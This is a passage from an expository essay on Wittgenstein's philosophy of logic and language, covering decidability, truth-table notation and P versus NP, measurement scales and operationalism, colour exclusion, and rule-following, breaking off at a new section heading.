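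These results depend on Weiss's assumptions. If there are finitely many objects, and we know how many, tautologies are decidable. If there are infinitely many but we drop the rule-generated lists, a machine can again list the tautologies. Weiss concludes that there is no single way for logical relations to show themselves in signs that works for every number of objects. This is a more serious problem for Wittgenstein than undecidability alone, because it means his refusal to prejudge that number conflicts with his claim that the sign is enough.

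Ferreira (2023), in *The Expressive Power of the N-Operator and the Decidability of Logic*, agrees that N can express all of first-order logic and that remarks 6.1 to 6.13 conflict with what Church and Turing proved. On Ferreira's account, Wittgenstein's reasons for believing in decidability were purely philosophical, and some of Wittgenstein's criticisms of Frege and Russell lose their justification. Wittgenstein had held that a good notation would make their axioms and laws of inference superfluous. No notation can do this in general for logic with relations, so we have to search for proofs, and Frege and Russell's axiomatic method still has a use.

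*A Logical Refutation of Wittgenstein's Early Philosophy of Logic* explains that a follower of Wittgenstein could resist by accepting the formula about program D but denying that we may interpret it as being about D. Wittgenstein had treated Russell's paradox in a similar way, arguing that a proper notation cannot express it. The paper grants that the follower would not be arguing against Turing's proof, only declining to accept its principles.

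The resistance is hard to sustain if somebody produces an actual program meant to decide validity. We can build D from that program and write down the corresponding formula. If the program classifies the formula as valid, D runs forever. The follower then has to accept a valid formula whose first half correctly describes a machine and whose second half is false of the same machine. It is hard to see what "valid" would still mean. If the program classifies the formula as not valid, D stops, and the record of its run gives us a proof of the formula. If the program never gives a result, it has failed to decide validity.

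The same paper also includes an argument meant to convince such a follower without using programs that read their own text. It argues that looking for a pattern in a rewritten formula works for limited parts of logic but cannot work for all of it. By the paper's own account, this argument refutes only Wittgenstein's idea of a decision method and does not replace the general proof.

### A notation that is quick enough to use

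Truth tables decide every formula without "every" and "some", so for these formulas Wittgenstein seems to have his ideal notation. Carapezza and D'Agostino (2010) object in *Logic and the Myth of the Perfect Language* that nobody could use it. They start with a puzzle that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano published in 1925. A hotelier with six beds claims to give seven travellers a bed each, but he counts one traveller twice. Seven people obviously cannot each have their own bed if there are only six, and we can express this as a tautology. It uses 42 elementary propositions of the form "this traveller has this bed", one for each pairing of a traveller with a bed. The tautology takes 979 symbols in ordinary logical notation, but its truth table has 4,398,046,511,104 rows.

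A better notation might avoid this explosion. Carapezza and D'Agostino require that we can translate formulas into it quickly and then quickly recognize every tautology. Truth tables allow quick recognition relative to their enormous size, but formulas cannot be translated into them quickly.

A method is "quick" here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a quick method can answer. The class *NP* contains those for which a quick method can check a proposed solution showing that the answer is "yes". For example, it may be very hard to find three hundred people on a social network who are all friends with one another, but once somebody names them, checking the friendships is easy. Every question in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

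One question in NP is whether some row of a formula's truth table makes it true. Finding such a row may take a long search, but checking one is easy. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that we can quickly translate every question in NP into a question of this kind. If we had the notation Carapezza and D'Agostino describe, we could find out whether a formula is true in some row by putting "not" in front of it, translating the result into that notation and checking whether it is a tautology. The original formula is true in at least one row exactly when the result is not a tautology. This would be quick, so every question in NP would be in P, and P would equal NP.

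The converse also holds. If P equals NP, we can quickly work out whether a formula is a tautology and, if it is, put a star in front of it. This would be a poor notation by Wittgenstein's standards, since the star doesn't show *why* the formula is a tautology, but it meets both demands. A practical ideal notation for this part of logic therefore exists if and only if P equals NP.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had just published proofs that two related classes in algebra, VP and VNP, are different. Many experts had thought this had to be proved before anyone could prove that P and NP are different, as most researchers believe they are. If they are different, no notation can both make all tautologies quick to recognize and be quick to translate formulas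 into.

Wittgenstein might have said that time and paper do not matter to logic. Carapezza and D'Agostino reply that an ideal notation was supposed to let us *see* that one proposition follows from another. They cite Pasquale Frascolla's remark that only a logically omniscient being could see all such relations, so it is unclear in what sense they show themselves to anyone else. The reply is fair against Wittgenstein's talk of recognizing tautologies "by mere inspection" (6.122), because nobody can inspect four trillion rows. It has less force against 6.126, where he says only that one can calculate.

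The hotel example also shows how much the speed of a proof depends on the system we choose. Carapezza and D'Agostino mention formal systems that prove this family of tautologies quickly. If P and NP are different, each such system must be slow on some other family. They suggest using a growing network of systems, each suited to certain problems.

The exact definition of "quick" does not always match what people can do in practice. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes this hypothesis as the claim that searching for a row that makes a formula true takes exponential time in the worst case. The new method's running time grows more slowly than that, but still too fast to count as quick. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method still amounts to trying every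 row unless the formula has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow describes similar gaps in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or the classes might differ while existing programs go on solving the formulas people care about.

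## Describing the world with a grid: measurement from 1921 to 1971 and its later defenders

Wittgenstein expected a notation for logic to make every tautology visible, but he expected less from the notation of physics. At 6.341 of the *Tractatus*, he compares Newtonian mechanics to a net laid over a white surface with irregular black spots. We can describe the spots as closely as we like, whatever their shape, by using a fine enough square mesh and stating whether each square is black or white. A mesh of triangles or hexagons would also work, and for some pictures a coarse triangular mesh is more accurate than a finer square one.

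Wittgenstein gives no rule for squares that are partly black, so here a square counts as black if its centre lies inside the spot. In this example, the spot is a disc of radius 5, and two lines of the mesh cross at its centre.

| Side of each cell | Black cells | Their area | Length of their outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 75 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 316 | 79 | 40 |

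The disc's true area is about 78.5. The coarsest mesh turns the disc into a square, but smaller cells bring the measured area close to the true value. The measured outline never gets closer to the true circumference of about 31.4, because a staircase cutting across a corner is as long as the corner's two sides together, however small its steps. Anyone who knows that the spot is a disc can still work out the circumference from the recorded area, and the finest mesh in the table gives 31.5.

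No mesh of this kind records the disc's colour. If "black" just means that the spot covers the centre of the cell, a red disc and a blue disc of the same size produce the same list of cells, however small the cells are. A finer mesh improves precision, but an omitted dimension such as colour needs another sign, such as an "R" for red. With that sign, even the coarsest mesh gets the colour right while getting the shape badly wrong. People who complain that numbers leave something out may mean that the numbers are imprecise or that they omit a dimension, and more decimal places help only with imprecision.

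Wittgenstein used the net to explain what laws of nature are. We can describe any picture with some mesh or other, so we learn nothing about a particular picture from being able to do so. But we do learn something about it if a mesh of a certain fineness describes it *completely* (6.342). For example, a mesh of side 5 can completely describe a square of side 10 but not a disc. Similarly, he thought, we learn about the world from the particular way Newtonian mechanics describes it, not from the fact that mechanics can describe it. Laws such as the law of causality are about the net and not about what the net describes (6.35).

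This account fits some laws better than others. Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. If we can assume any forces we like, we can describe every possible motion this way, just as we can describe any spots with a mesh. Newton's law of gravity specifies a particular force, so it can be wrong. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the law predicts.

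At 6.36 Wittgenstein also suggests "There are natural laws" as a possible wording for a law of causality, but he adds that nobody can say this and that it shows itself. His remarks about the net cast doubt on whether it is unsayable. He accepts that we learn something about the world from the fact that one system of mechanics describes it more simply than another. We can then also describe a world in which no system is simpler than a bare list of events. "There are natural laws" rules out such a world, so it seems to be a proposition by his own standards.

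### Colours that exclude each other

A cell of the mesh cannot be both black and white. This was a serious problem for Wittgenstein, because in the *Tractatus* elementary propositions are independent of each other, so any two of them can be true together. At 6.3751 he says that a point in the visual field cannot have two colours at once. He recognised only logical impossibility, so he had to call "This point is red and green" a contradiction. It follows that "This point is red" and "This point is green" are not both elementary, and that further analysis must show the contradiction.

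Wittgenstein gives no such analysis. He only remarks that in physics the contradiction appears as the impossibility of a particle having two velocities at once, and so being in two places at once. Ramsey objected in his 1923 review that analysing colours as vibrations merely moves the difficulty, because we would still have to explain the necessary properties of space, time and matter.

Lugg (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, replies that Wittgenstein mentions physics as a parallel case and is not trying to analyse colour. Lugg finds the real explanation in 2.0131, where Wittgenstein says that a speck in the visual field must have some colour and has "a colour space" around it. Colour is then like position on a map. We can write "point p is red" as c(p) = red, where the function c gives each point its colour. A function has only one value for each argument, so c(p) cannot be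 both red and green, just as 2 + 1 cannot be both 3 and 4.

This explains the exclusion well, but it does not preserve the independence of elementary propositions. If "c(p) = red" is elementary, then "c(p) = green" presumably is too, and they cannot both be true. Lugg suggests that Wittgenstein regarded mathematics as an extension of logic, which would make the clash logical. But Wittgenstein says at 4.211 of the *Tractatus* that no elementary proposition can contradict another.

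A truth table for two independent propositions has four rows, which allow sixteen truth-functions. If p is "This point is red" and q is "This point is green", the row in which both are true is impossible, which leaves three rows and eight truth-functions. "Not both p and q" is true in all three, so it is now a tautology, though it is not one when p and q are about rain and cold. Ten propositions that give a patch ten different degrees of brightness would have 1,024 rows, but only ten of these are possible if every patch has exactly one of the degrees. To know which rows to delete, we have to know what the letters stand for, whereas according to the *Tractatus* the signs of logic should be enough.

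### Numbers inside elementary propositions

Wittgenstein returned to Cambridge in January 1929 and wrote a short paper, *Some Remarks on Logical Form*, for a philosophers' meeting that July. In it, he gives up the independence of elementary propositions and argues that numbers must be part of their structure. He imagines cross-wires and a scale drawn in our field of vision. "[6–9, 3–8] R" then means that the patch from 6 to 9 on one axis and from 3 to 8 on the other is red. The "R" needs more analysis, because redness comes in degrees, which also require numbers.

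He had earlier thought he could analyse a statement of degree into a list, like a list of what is in his pocket: a penny, a shilling, two keys, and nothing else. In the paper he tries this with brightness. Let E(b) mean that a thing E has one unit of brightness. If we analyse "E has two units" as "E(b) and E(b)", it means only that E has one unit, because saying the same thing twice adds nothing. If we distinguish the two units and write "E(b′) and E(b″)", we could ask which of them a thing with only one unit has, and Wittgenstein calls this absurd.

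Another attempt would be "at least one unit, at least two units, and not at least three". This gives the right answer, but having at least two units implies having at least one, so these propositions are not independent either.

One method does preserve independence. Two yes-or-no propositions can code four degrees of brightness as binary numbers:

| First digit is 1 | Second digit is 1 | Degree |
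|---|---|---|
| true | true | 3 |
| true | false | 2 |
| false | true | 1 |
| false | false | 0 |

All four rows are possible, and no two degrees can occur together. Wittgenstein could object that nothing we see corresponds to "the second digit is 1", which is true of degrees 1 and 3 and false of degree 2. He wanted his notation to have the same structure as the phenomena, which is reasonable, but he needs this as an extra premise. Lugg is right that the paper asserts without proof that we cannot analyse degrees any further.

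Wittgenstein now accepts that elementary propositions can clash, but he distinguishes this *exclusion* from contradiction. A place in the visual field has room for only one colour, as a chair has room for only one person. He therefore deletes the top row of the truth table for "red here now" and "blue here now", where both are true, instead of writing "false" in it. A perfect notation would have rules for such deletions, but he admits that nobody can write them until the analysis is complete. We have to discover the forms of elementary propositions by examining colours, sounds and space, "in a certain sense a posteriori". In the *Tractatus* he had hoped to settle the general form of every proposition without such an examination. He soon disowned the paper, and at the meeting he spoke about infinity in mathematics instead.

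Wittgenstein may have had an earlier reason than colour for bringing in numbers. *Numbers in Elementary Propositions* (Nakano, 2017) finds it in the 1929 manuscripts, where he looks for an "expansible sign" to represent visual space. Suppose we described what we see with a fixed mesh whose cells were the smallest visible patches. A spot that moved smoothly would have to jump from cell to cell. If we could see the jumps, the movement would not look smooth, and if we couldn't, the cells would be smaller than the smallest visible patches. Decimals avoid this problem because we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5, then keep dividing the halves.

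Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus* that a proposition is laid against reality like a ruler. Lugg reports that Wittgenstein corrected this on 25 December 1929, telling Schlick and Friedrich Waismann that a whole *system* of propositions is laid against reality. If we measure a plank at 80 centimetres, we don't need a second measurement to know that it isn't 90. In the same way, seeing that a point is blue tells us that it is not red, green or yellow.

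### Four kinds of scale

Propositions can exclude each other without forming a scale. A person with blood group A does not have group B, but neither group is greater than the other. So an attribute must meet some further condition to be measurable, and scientists disagreed about what that condition was.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether it was possible to measure sensations. They debated for seven years and focused their final report of 1940 on one example, a scale of loudness published in 1938. One of the 19 members held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who helped invent the loudness scale, thought the quarrel was about the meaning of the word "measurement".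 *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. The paper then sorts scales by how far we can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
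| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Length |

Changing the scale shows which statements describe the thing measured and which depend only on our numbers. The ratio of 60 °C to 30 °C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140° and 86°, a ratio of about 1.6. The step from 30 to 60 °C, however, is twice the step from 15 to 30 °C on both scales, since in Fahrenheit the steps are 54 and 27 degrees. Differences on these two scales are therefore informative, even though ratios of temperatures are not.

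Statisticians have criticised this scheme since it appeared. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that designers of statistical software have used it as a guide while ignoring the old criticisms and later advances in data analysis. One difficulty is that a number's type can depend on what we want to know. The number 126 on a cloakroom ticket is only a label to the ticket's owner. But if the attendant hands out the tickets in order, starting at 1, we can also infer from the number that at least 126 people have left a coat.

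### Length and pain

Stevens's definition allows almost any consistent rule. The *representational theory* sets a stricter condition. David Krantz, R. Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave it its standard form in 1971. They require a proof that relations among the numbers can match relations among the things, as IEEE's *Measurement Theory* explains. For length, we compare rods by laying them side by side and add them by laying them end to end. We can then prove that suitable numbers exist if the rods behave as follows:

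- We can rank any two rods, and if a is at least as long as b, and b at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c.
- When we join rods, their order and grouping make no difference to the total length.
- Joining equal rods to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.
- Adding a rod always makes the whole longer.
- Enough copies of a short rod will outreach any longer one.

The proof also shows how to find the numbers. We choose a unit rod and count how many copies fit along the rod we want to measure. If 7 fit but 8 do not, its length is between 7 and 8 units. We then lay ten copies of the measured rod end to end. If 74 units fit along them but 75 do not, its length is between 7.4 and 7.5. With more copies, we can narrow the range as far as we like. The only free choice is the unit, so length is measured on a ratio scale.

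Real rods meet these conditions only approximately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that rod a may look as long as b, and b as long as c, while a is visibly longer than c.

Suppose patients rate their pain from 0 to 10. A patient can usually say that the pain is worse than it was an hour ago, so the ratings have an order. But there is no obvious way to lay two pains end to end, and no reason to assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about surveys in which people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7.

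This affects which conclusions the ratings support. Suppose three patients report 2, 3 and 9 after treatment A, and three others report 5, 5 and 5 after treatment B. The average is lower for A (about 4.7 against 5), so A looks better. If the ratings record only order, squaring them all loses no information. The averages are then about 31.3 for A and 25 for B, so B looks better. The middle rating favours A both times, since 3 is less than 5 and 9 is less than 25. Stevens says that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal scores, but that doing so often leads to useful results and banning it would probably serve no good purpose.

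Letting patients rate their pain as 7.3 instead of 7 would not make the steps on the scale equal, because that depends on the rule for assigning numbers. It also would not record whether the pain burns or throbs. The scale omits that dimension, like the colour of the disc, and recording it needs a separate question.

None of this proves that pain is unmeasurable. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes later agreed with critics that the classical models of measurement were mostly unsuited to psychology, but rejected their conclusion that sound psychological measurement was impossible. Luce and the statistician John Tukey had published one alternative, *conjoint measurement*, in 1964. It requires only a ranking, provided that two factors contribute to what we are ranking.

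Suppose a volunteer compares the pain of touching warm plates for different lengths of time. Moving from plate 1 to the hotter plate 2 exactly makes up for shortening the touch from ten seconds to five, and so does moving from plate 2 to plate 3. We can treat the two increases in heat as equal steps in painfulness, but only if they also match for other changes in duration. If they do, and the order meets a few more conditions, we get an interval scale without adding two pains. If they don't match, this method gives no scale. The volunteer's comparisons are enough to show whether that person's pain can be measured this way, but comparing two people's pain would take further evidence.

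Newer work in the philosophy of measurement focuses more on instruments. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes a shift towards the history and materials of measurement and towards scientists' models of it. Metal rods expand when warm, for instance, so a careful comparison already depends on a theory of heat. Rizza (2025) defends the older mathematical theory and complains that recent critics, including Tal, have cut it off from the scientific research that motivated it. The pain example gives Rizza some support, because an experimenter can use a proof about plates and seconds to decide which comparisons to make, even though the proof is not very informative by itself.

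### Concepts as procedures

Wittgenstein says at 6.3611 that we can compare a process only with another process, such as the movement of a chronometer, and not with "the passage of time", because there is no such thing. In 1927 the American physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar idea into a general doctrine. According to *operationalism*, the meaning of a quantity is the set of operations we use to measure it. "Length" means what we do with rods, and if nobody can describe an operation for a supposed quantity, the word for it has no meaning in physics. The Vienna Circle applied a similar test to whole statements.

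A recent group of papers combines this idea with the form of the *Tractatus*. Covoni and Rovelli (2025) base *Tractatus Quanticus* on relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which a physical quantity has a value only in relation to some other system. They treat a measurement as an ordinary physical interaction, so a thermometer can have a "perspective" just as a person can. Their first proposition is "The world is everything that is the case from some perspective", and their last is "What we do not have information about, we must pass over in silence."

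Taken literally, the last one is too strict. Astronomers could sensibly discuss the far side of the moon before anyone had seen it. Covoni and Rovelli themselves accept that we can think about parts of the world we have no information on, since we may have some idea of what is possible there. They even say in their preface that it is "not such a bad idea" to keep talking where one cannot speak.

In *Against Totalitarianism*, their introduction to *Tractatus Quanticus*, Ismael and Price (2026) draw the larger conclusion that there is no description of the world from outside every perspective, and no shared world that the perspectives are views of. Quantum mechanics alone does not establish this, because other interpretations of the theory do not imply it.

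Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Tractatus de Conscientia*, apply a rule of silence to consciousness. They call two accounts of what goes on inside a system *observationally equivalent*, relative to a set of protocols (specified ways of testing the system), if every protocol in the set would produce the same records with the same probabilities under either account. For example, "the disc is red" and "the disc is blue" are equivalent relative to every mesh that records only which cells the disc covers. They stop being equivalent if we add a colour filter to the protocols.

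Sienicki and Sienicki argue that nobody can measure a private label for what an experience is like. Such a label would have to distinguish two systems even when all possible records of them agree. But reading the label would itself produce a record, so the records would not all agree. The argument is valid but proves very little, because it rules out measuring a difference that no measurement could reveal and gives no reason to think that experiences differ in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki end, as Wittgenstein did, with "we must be silent", but they do not claim that what is private is unreal. They hold that a difference no possible protocol could detect may be felt or imagined but is not science.

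They also suggest measuring how unified a system is by taking the information that the present state of the whole gives about its next state, then subtracting the information that each part's present state gives about that part's own next state. Take two switches, set at random, that swap settings every second. The two present settings together determine both of the next ones, which is two bits of information. Each switch's present setting gives no information about its own next setting, so the surplus is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If we treat the pair as a single part, the surplus is 2 − 2 = 0.

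Nobody thinks two switches are conscious, and the result depends on how we divide the system. Stevens would call this measurement of some sort because the rule is exact, but the number may still not measure what we hoped. Sienicki and Sienicki (July 2026) called the quantity only a "schematic candidate diagnostic" in *The New Tractatus Program*.

The July paper also weakens the rule of silence. Science cannot know in advance that *no possible* protocol will ever separate two claims, so the paper now requires silence only where no *specified* and physically possible protocol does. This rule is easier to apply, but it makes the limit temporary. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the sun from dark lines in its light. The July rule correctly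 implies that an astronomer in 1835 had no scientific basis for distinguishing a star that contains iron from one that does not. Silence would still have been poor advice, because somebody has to state a difference before anyone can look for a way to detect it.

### One concept, several procedures

The main objection to operationalism is that scientists often measure the same quantity in several ways. They measure the length of a room with a rod and the distance to the moon by timing a reflected laser pulse. If "length" means the procedure used to measure it, the word names two different concepts here. We could not then say that the rod and the laser give the same length for a corridor, or that one of them is inaccurate. Similarly, when a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer give different readings for the same bath of water, physicists ask which is closer to the true temperature,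 but a strict operationalist would have to say that each correctly measures its own quantity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* reports that Bridgman later stopped presenting operationalism as a complete theory of meaning. The same notes describe a moderate version by the philosopher Hasok Chang, who does not reduce meaning to operations and uses operationalism to explain how scientists extend a concept to new conditions. For example, mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless below that point. To measure −60 °C, physicists need another procedure, which they can check against mercury in the range where both work. If the two agree there, physicists have a reason to think that the new procedure still measures temperature at −60 °C, though agreement doesn't guarantee it.

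Sienicki and Sienicki also need this moderate version, because they recommend looking for agreement between what people report, how they act and what happens in their brains. If "conscious" meant something different for each test, agreement between the tests would not be evidence of anything beyond their results.

With this change, operationalism no longer implies that a claim without a test is meaningless. Someone may say that two patients who both rate their pain at 6 are in different amounts of pain. We understand the claim and can ask for evidence.

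## Wittgenstein on Gödel, Turing and following a rule, 1929 to 1951

When Wittgenstein allowed numbers in elementary propositions in 1929, he still believed that language had a single limit. He defended this view in a talk at Cambridge, probably to a society called the Heretics. The talk's first published edition, *A Lecture on Ethics* (1965), dates it between September 1929 and December 1930.

In the *Lecture on Ethics*, Wittgenstein contrasts playing tennis badly with telling a preposterous lie to separate relative judgements of value from absolute ones. "This is the right way to Grantchester" is relative, because it only means that this way gets you there soonest. An absolutely right road would be one that everybody, on seeing it, had to take or else feel ashamed, and he thinks there is no such thing. He imagines someone who knows everything and writes it all down in a big book. The book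 describes a murder in full, including everyone's feelings about it, but it contains no ethical judgement and puts the murder on the same level as the fall of a stone.

Two experiences still tempted Wittgenstein to speak of absolute value: wondering that the world exists, and feeling safe whatever happens. He says both descriptions are nonsense. We can wonder at the size of a huge dog because we can imagine a smaller one, but he could not imagine the world not existing. Someone who has had whooping cough is safe from catching it again, but nobody is safe from everything. Both objections rely on his earlier requirement that whatever we say must be able to be false. The LWP's Blog, run by a project that publishes Wittgenstein's works online, traces the lecture's position to the *Tractatus*, which the lecture never mentions.

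Wittgenstein then considers the objection that absolute value may be an ordinary fact that philosophers have not yet analysed correctly. He answers that he would reject any meaningful description of it "on the ground of its significance", that is, because it made sense. No counterexample could therefore refute the limit he draws, but the limit then looks like a decision about what to count as ethics, much as Ayer's principle was a decision about what to count as meaningful. Wittgenstein calls the attempt to talk about ethics a hopeless running against the walls of our cage, but says he deeply respects it.

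### Many languages instead of one

Over the next few years he gave up the theory of language behind his image of the cage. In the preface to his second book, *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953), he admits "grave mistakes" in the first. He thanks Ramsey for helping him see them and says he owes even more to the Cambridge economist Piero Sraffa. The book came out two years after his death.

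Near the beginning of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone. Wittgenstein asks us to think of these four words as a complete language. "Slab!" is an order, so it is neither true nor false, but the assistant understands it. Wittgenstein calls a language together with the activities it belongs to a *language-game*. His other examples include reporting an event, giving an object's measurements, guessing riddles, telling jokes, thanking and praying. He says there are countless kinds, and that new ones appear while others die out.

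The *Tractatus* had drawn its limit from the general form of the proposition, which required all meaningful sentences to have something in common. In the *Investigations* an imaginary critic complains that Wittgenstein never says what all language-games have in common, and he replies that nothing is common to them all. They resemble one another as games do. Chess can be won or lost, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it is not competing with anyone. Wittgenstein calls these overlapping similarities *family resemblances* and compares them to the fibres of a thread, none of which needs to run the thread's whole length.

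Examples cannot prove that games have nothing in common, because someone may still find a feature they all share. The philosopher Bernard Suits suggested in 1978 that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which fits chess and may even fit the child with the ball. But people used the word "game" without trouble long before Suits, so their understanding of the word did not depend on his definition.

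If language has no general form, we cannot derive a limit from that form. Particular languages still have limits. The builder's assistant cannot report that three slabs are left, because his language has no numerals and no reports. Wittgenstein later adds both, which lets the assistant make the report. He also asks whether our own language was complete before it had the symbols of chemistry and the calculus, and compares these additions to new suburbs around an old city.

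Carnap had also replaced the single limit with many, but his languages had exact rules from the start. Wittgenstein notes that saying "Stand roughly there" while pointing works perfectly well, though it draws no exact boundary. We can draw one for a special purpose, such as by defining a pace as 75 centimetres, but people could already measure in paces before that.

### The aroma of coffee

In §78 Wittgenstein lists three things a person may know: how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. He suggests that people who are surprised that someone can know a thing and be unable to say it are thinking of cases like the first, not the third.

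In a later remark, §610, Wittgenstein writes, "Describe the aroma of coffee—why can't it be done?" He goes on to ask what we lack the words *for*, where we got the idea that such a description must be possible, and whether we have ever missed having one. Mounce (1989) took the title *The Aroma of Coffee* from this passage.

These questions are useful because "describe" can mean several things. Suppose we give someone who has never smelled coffee ten unlabelled jars and a description ("burnt, bitter, a little like toast"). If this person picks the right jar, the description has worked for that purpose. If not, we can try better words, as wine tasters do. Even a successful description doesn't give this person the smell, but descriptions of other things, such as staircases, don't supply the things they describe either. People usually learn the aroma of coffee by smelling it, not by reading about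 it, but that is poor evidence that some truth about coffee can't be stated in any language.

### Adding 2

In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a pupil has learned to count, and we teach him to continue a series when we give the order "add 2". He does the exercises correctly up to 1000. When we ask him to go on, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. We tell him to look at what he has done, but he doesn't understand and says he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally takes our order as we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, then 6, and so on.

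All his earlier exercises fit both rules, so we cannot tell from them which one he was following. We want to say that our order settled which rule it was, and there are several ways to argue this.

We may say that we *meant* the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein agrees, but asks whether we also thought of him writing 1868 after 1866, and 100,036 after 100,034. We can't have thought of every step. "I already knew he should write 1002" means roughly that we would have said "1002" if someone had asked. Wittgenstein compares this to saying that we would have jumped in to save the pupil if he had fallen into a river.

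Or we may explain the rule with another rule, such as "Always write the next number but one." But the pupil can take this rule in his own way too, and "Make every step the same size" only helps if he and we count the same steps as equal. Wittgenstein also imagines a table with signs on the left and pictures on the right. We normally read straight across, but we could add a diagram of arrows to show that the table should be read diagonally. Then someone might ask how to read the arrows. At §198 he writes, "Any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets."

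If a rule always needed an interpretation, we could make any action fit it or conflict with it, so "right" and "wrong" would mean nothing. Wittgenstein concludes at §201 that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that we see it in what people do when they follow the rule or break it. For example, people who follow a signpost have learned to react to it in a certain way, and there is a regular custom of using signposts. Following a rule is a practice, and a person can think they are following one when they are not.

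Wittgenstein no longer suggests that anything stays hidden, though this may look like his old idea of showing what we cannot say. He writes of teaching someone with examples and practice, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself" (§208). Ramsey's dilemma was that what shows itself is either a truth, which we should then be able to state, or nothing at all. Here what shows itself is an ability, and a teacher can describe the exercises that produce it.

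For formal systems, the argument implies that written rules are not enough to produce a single proof, because someone also has to apply them. Lewis Carroll had made a similar point in 1895 with a Tortoise who accepts A and "if A then B" but refuses B. Achilles writes down the rule of inference as a further premise, and the Tortoise accepts this too but still refuses B.

A machine does not avoid the problem, even though its wheels turn without interpreting anything. Wittgenstein points out that real parts can bend, break off or melt. The laws of physics apply equally to a calculator that prints 1004 after 1000 and one that prints 1002, and we call the first one faulty because we use it for adding 2.

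None of this makes rules useless or arithmetic doubtful. For Wittgenstein, a signpost is in order if it normally gets people where they are going, even though we can imagine someone walking the wrong way. He also accepts that a formula can determine its results. People who have learned to use y = x² all get the same y from the same x, whereas y ≠ x² leaves y open. *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (Floyd, 2023) quotes one of Wittgenstein's last notebooks, in which he asks whether a multiplication would really be more certain if twenty people checked it.

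It is less clear what makes 1002 the *correct* answer. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that no fact about a single person settles this, and that we can only speak of correctness because a community agrees. If everyone wrote 1004, it would be better to say that they were using "add 2" for a different rule than that 1004 had become correct. It would still be false that 1000 + 2, as we use these signs, is 1004. But then we have to explain what our use of the signs consists in, and Wittgenstein offers only more descriptions of how people teach and correct each other. He thinks it is a mistake to want something deeper, as many readers do.

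### A contradiction and a bridge

Turing sent Wittgenstein his paper on computable numbers by early 1937, according to Floyd, and attended his Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1939. Livingston quotes their first exchange in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*. Wittgenstein asked how many numerals Turing had learned to write down. Turing answered, with some hesitation, ℵ₀ (aleph-null), the number of whole numbers. Wittgenstein agreed, but said that ℵ₀ is not an enormous number. Turing had learned a technique with no last step, not a very long list.

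Livingston concludes that Wittgenstein was probably never a finitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds overwhelming evidence that he always rejected the actual infinite. These views differ less than they seem to, because he accepted endless procedures and rejected only the idea of a finished infinite collection of their results.

Later in the course they argued about contradictions, according to the students' notes that Diamond edited. Wittgenstein asked why mathematicians were so afraid of a contradiction that nobody had found. Turing answered that the harm would come when someone applied the calculus, and a bridge might fall down. Wittgenstein replied that nothing had ever gone wrong in that way. He said that if somebody derived 2 × 2 = 369 from the liar paradox, we would just refuse to call it multiplication, and that we could also make it a rule to draw no conclusions from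 a contradiction. Turing objected that people could get round this rule and still reach any conclusion they liked.

Turing was right about the last point. Suppose a system proves p in one place and "not p" in another. From p we can infer "p or 2 × 2 = 369". This and "not p" give 2 × 2 = 369. No line of the proof is a contradiction, so a ban on reasoning from "p and not p" does not block it. To block it, we would have to give up one of the ordinary steps. Logicians have since built systems that do this, which lets them tolerate contradictions without proving everything.

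Wittgenstein was right about the history. Mathematicians in the eighteenth century used infinitely small quantities that they treated as zero in one line and as more than zero in another. Engineers could rely on their results because the mathematicians knew which steps to avoid. But someone who follows every rule without judgement, as Turing's machines do, cannot be trusted to avoid those steps, so the danger of a hidden contradiction depends on who is calculating.

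### Humans who calculate

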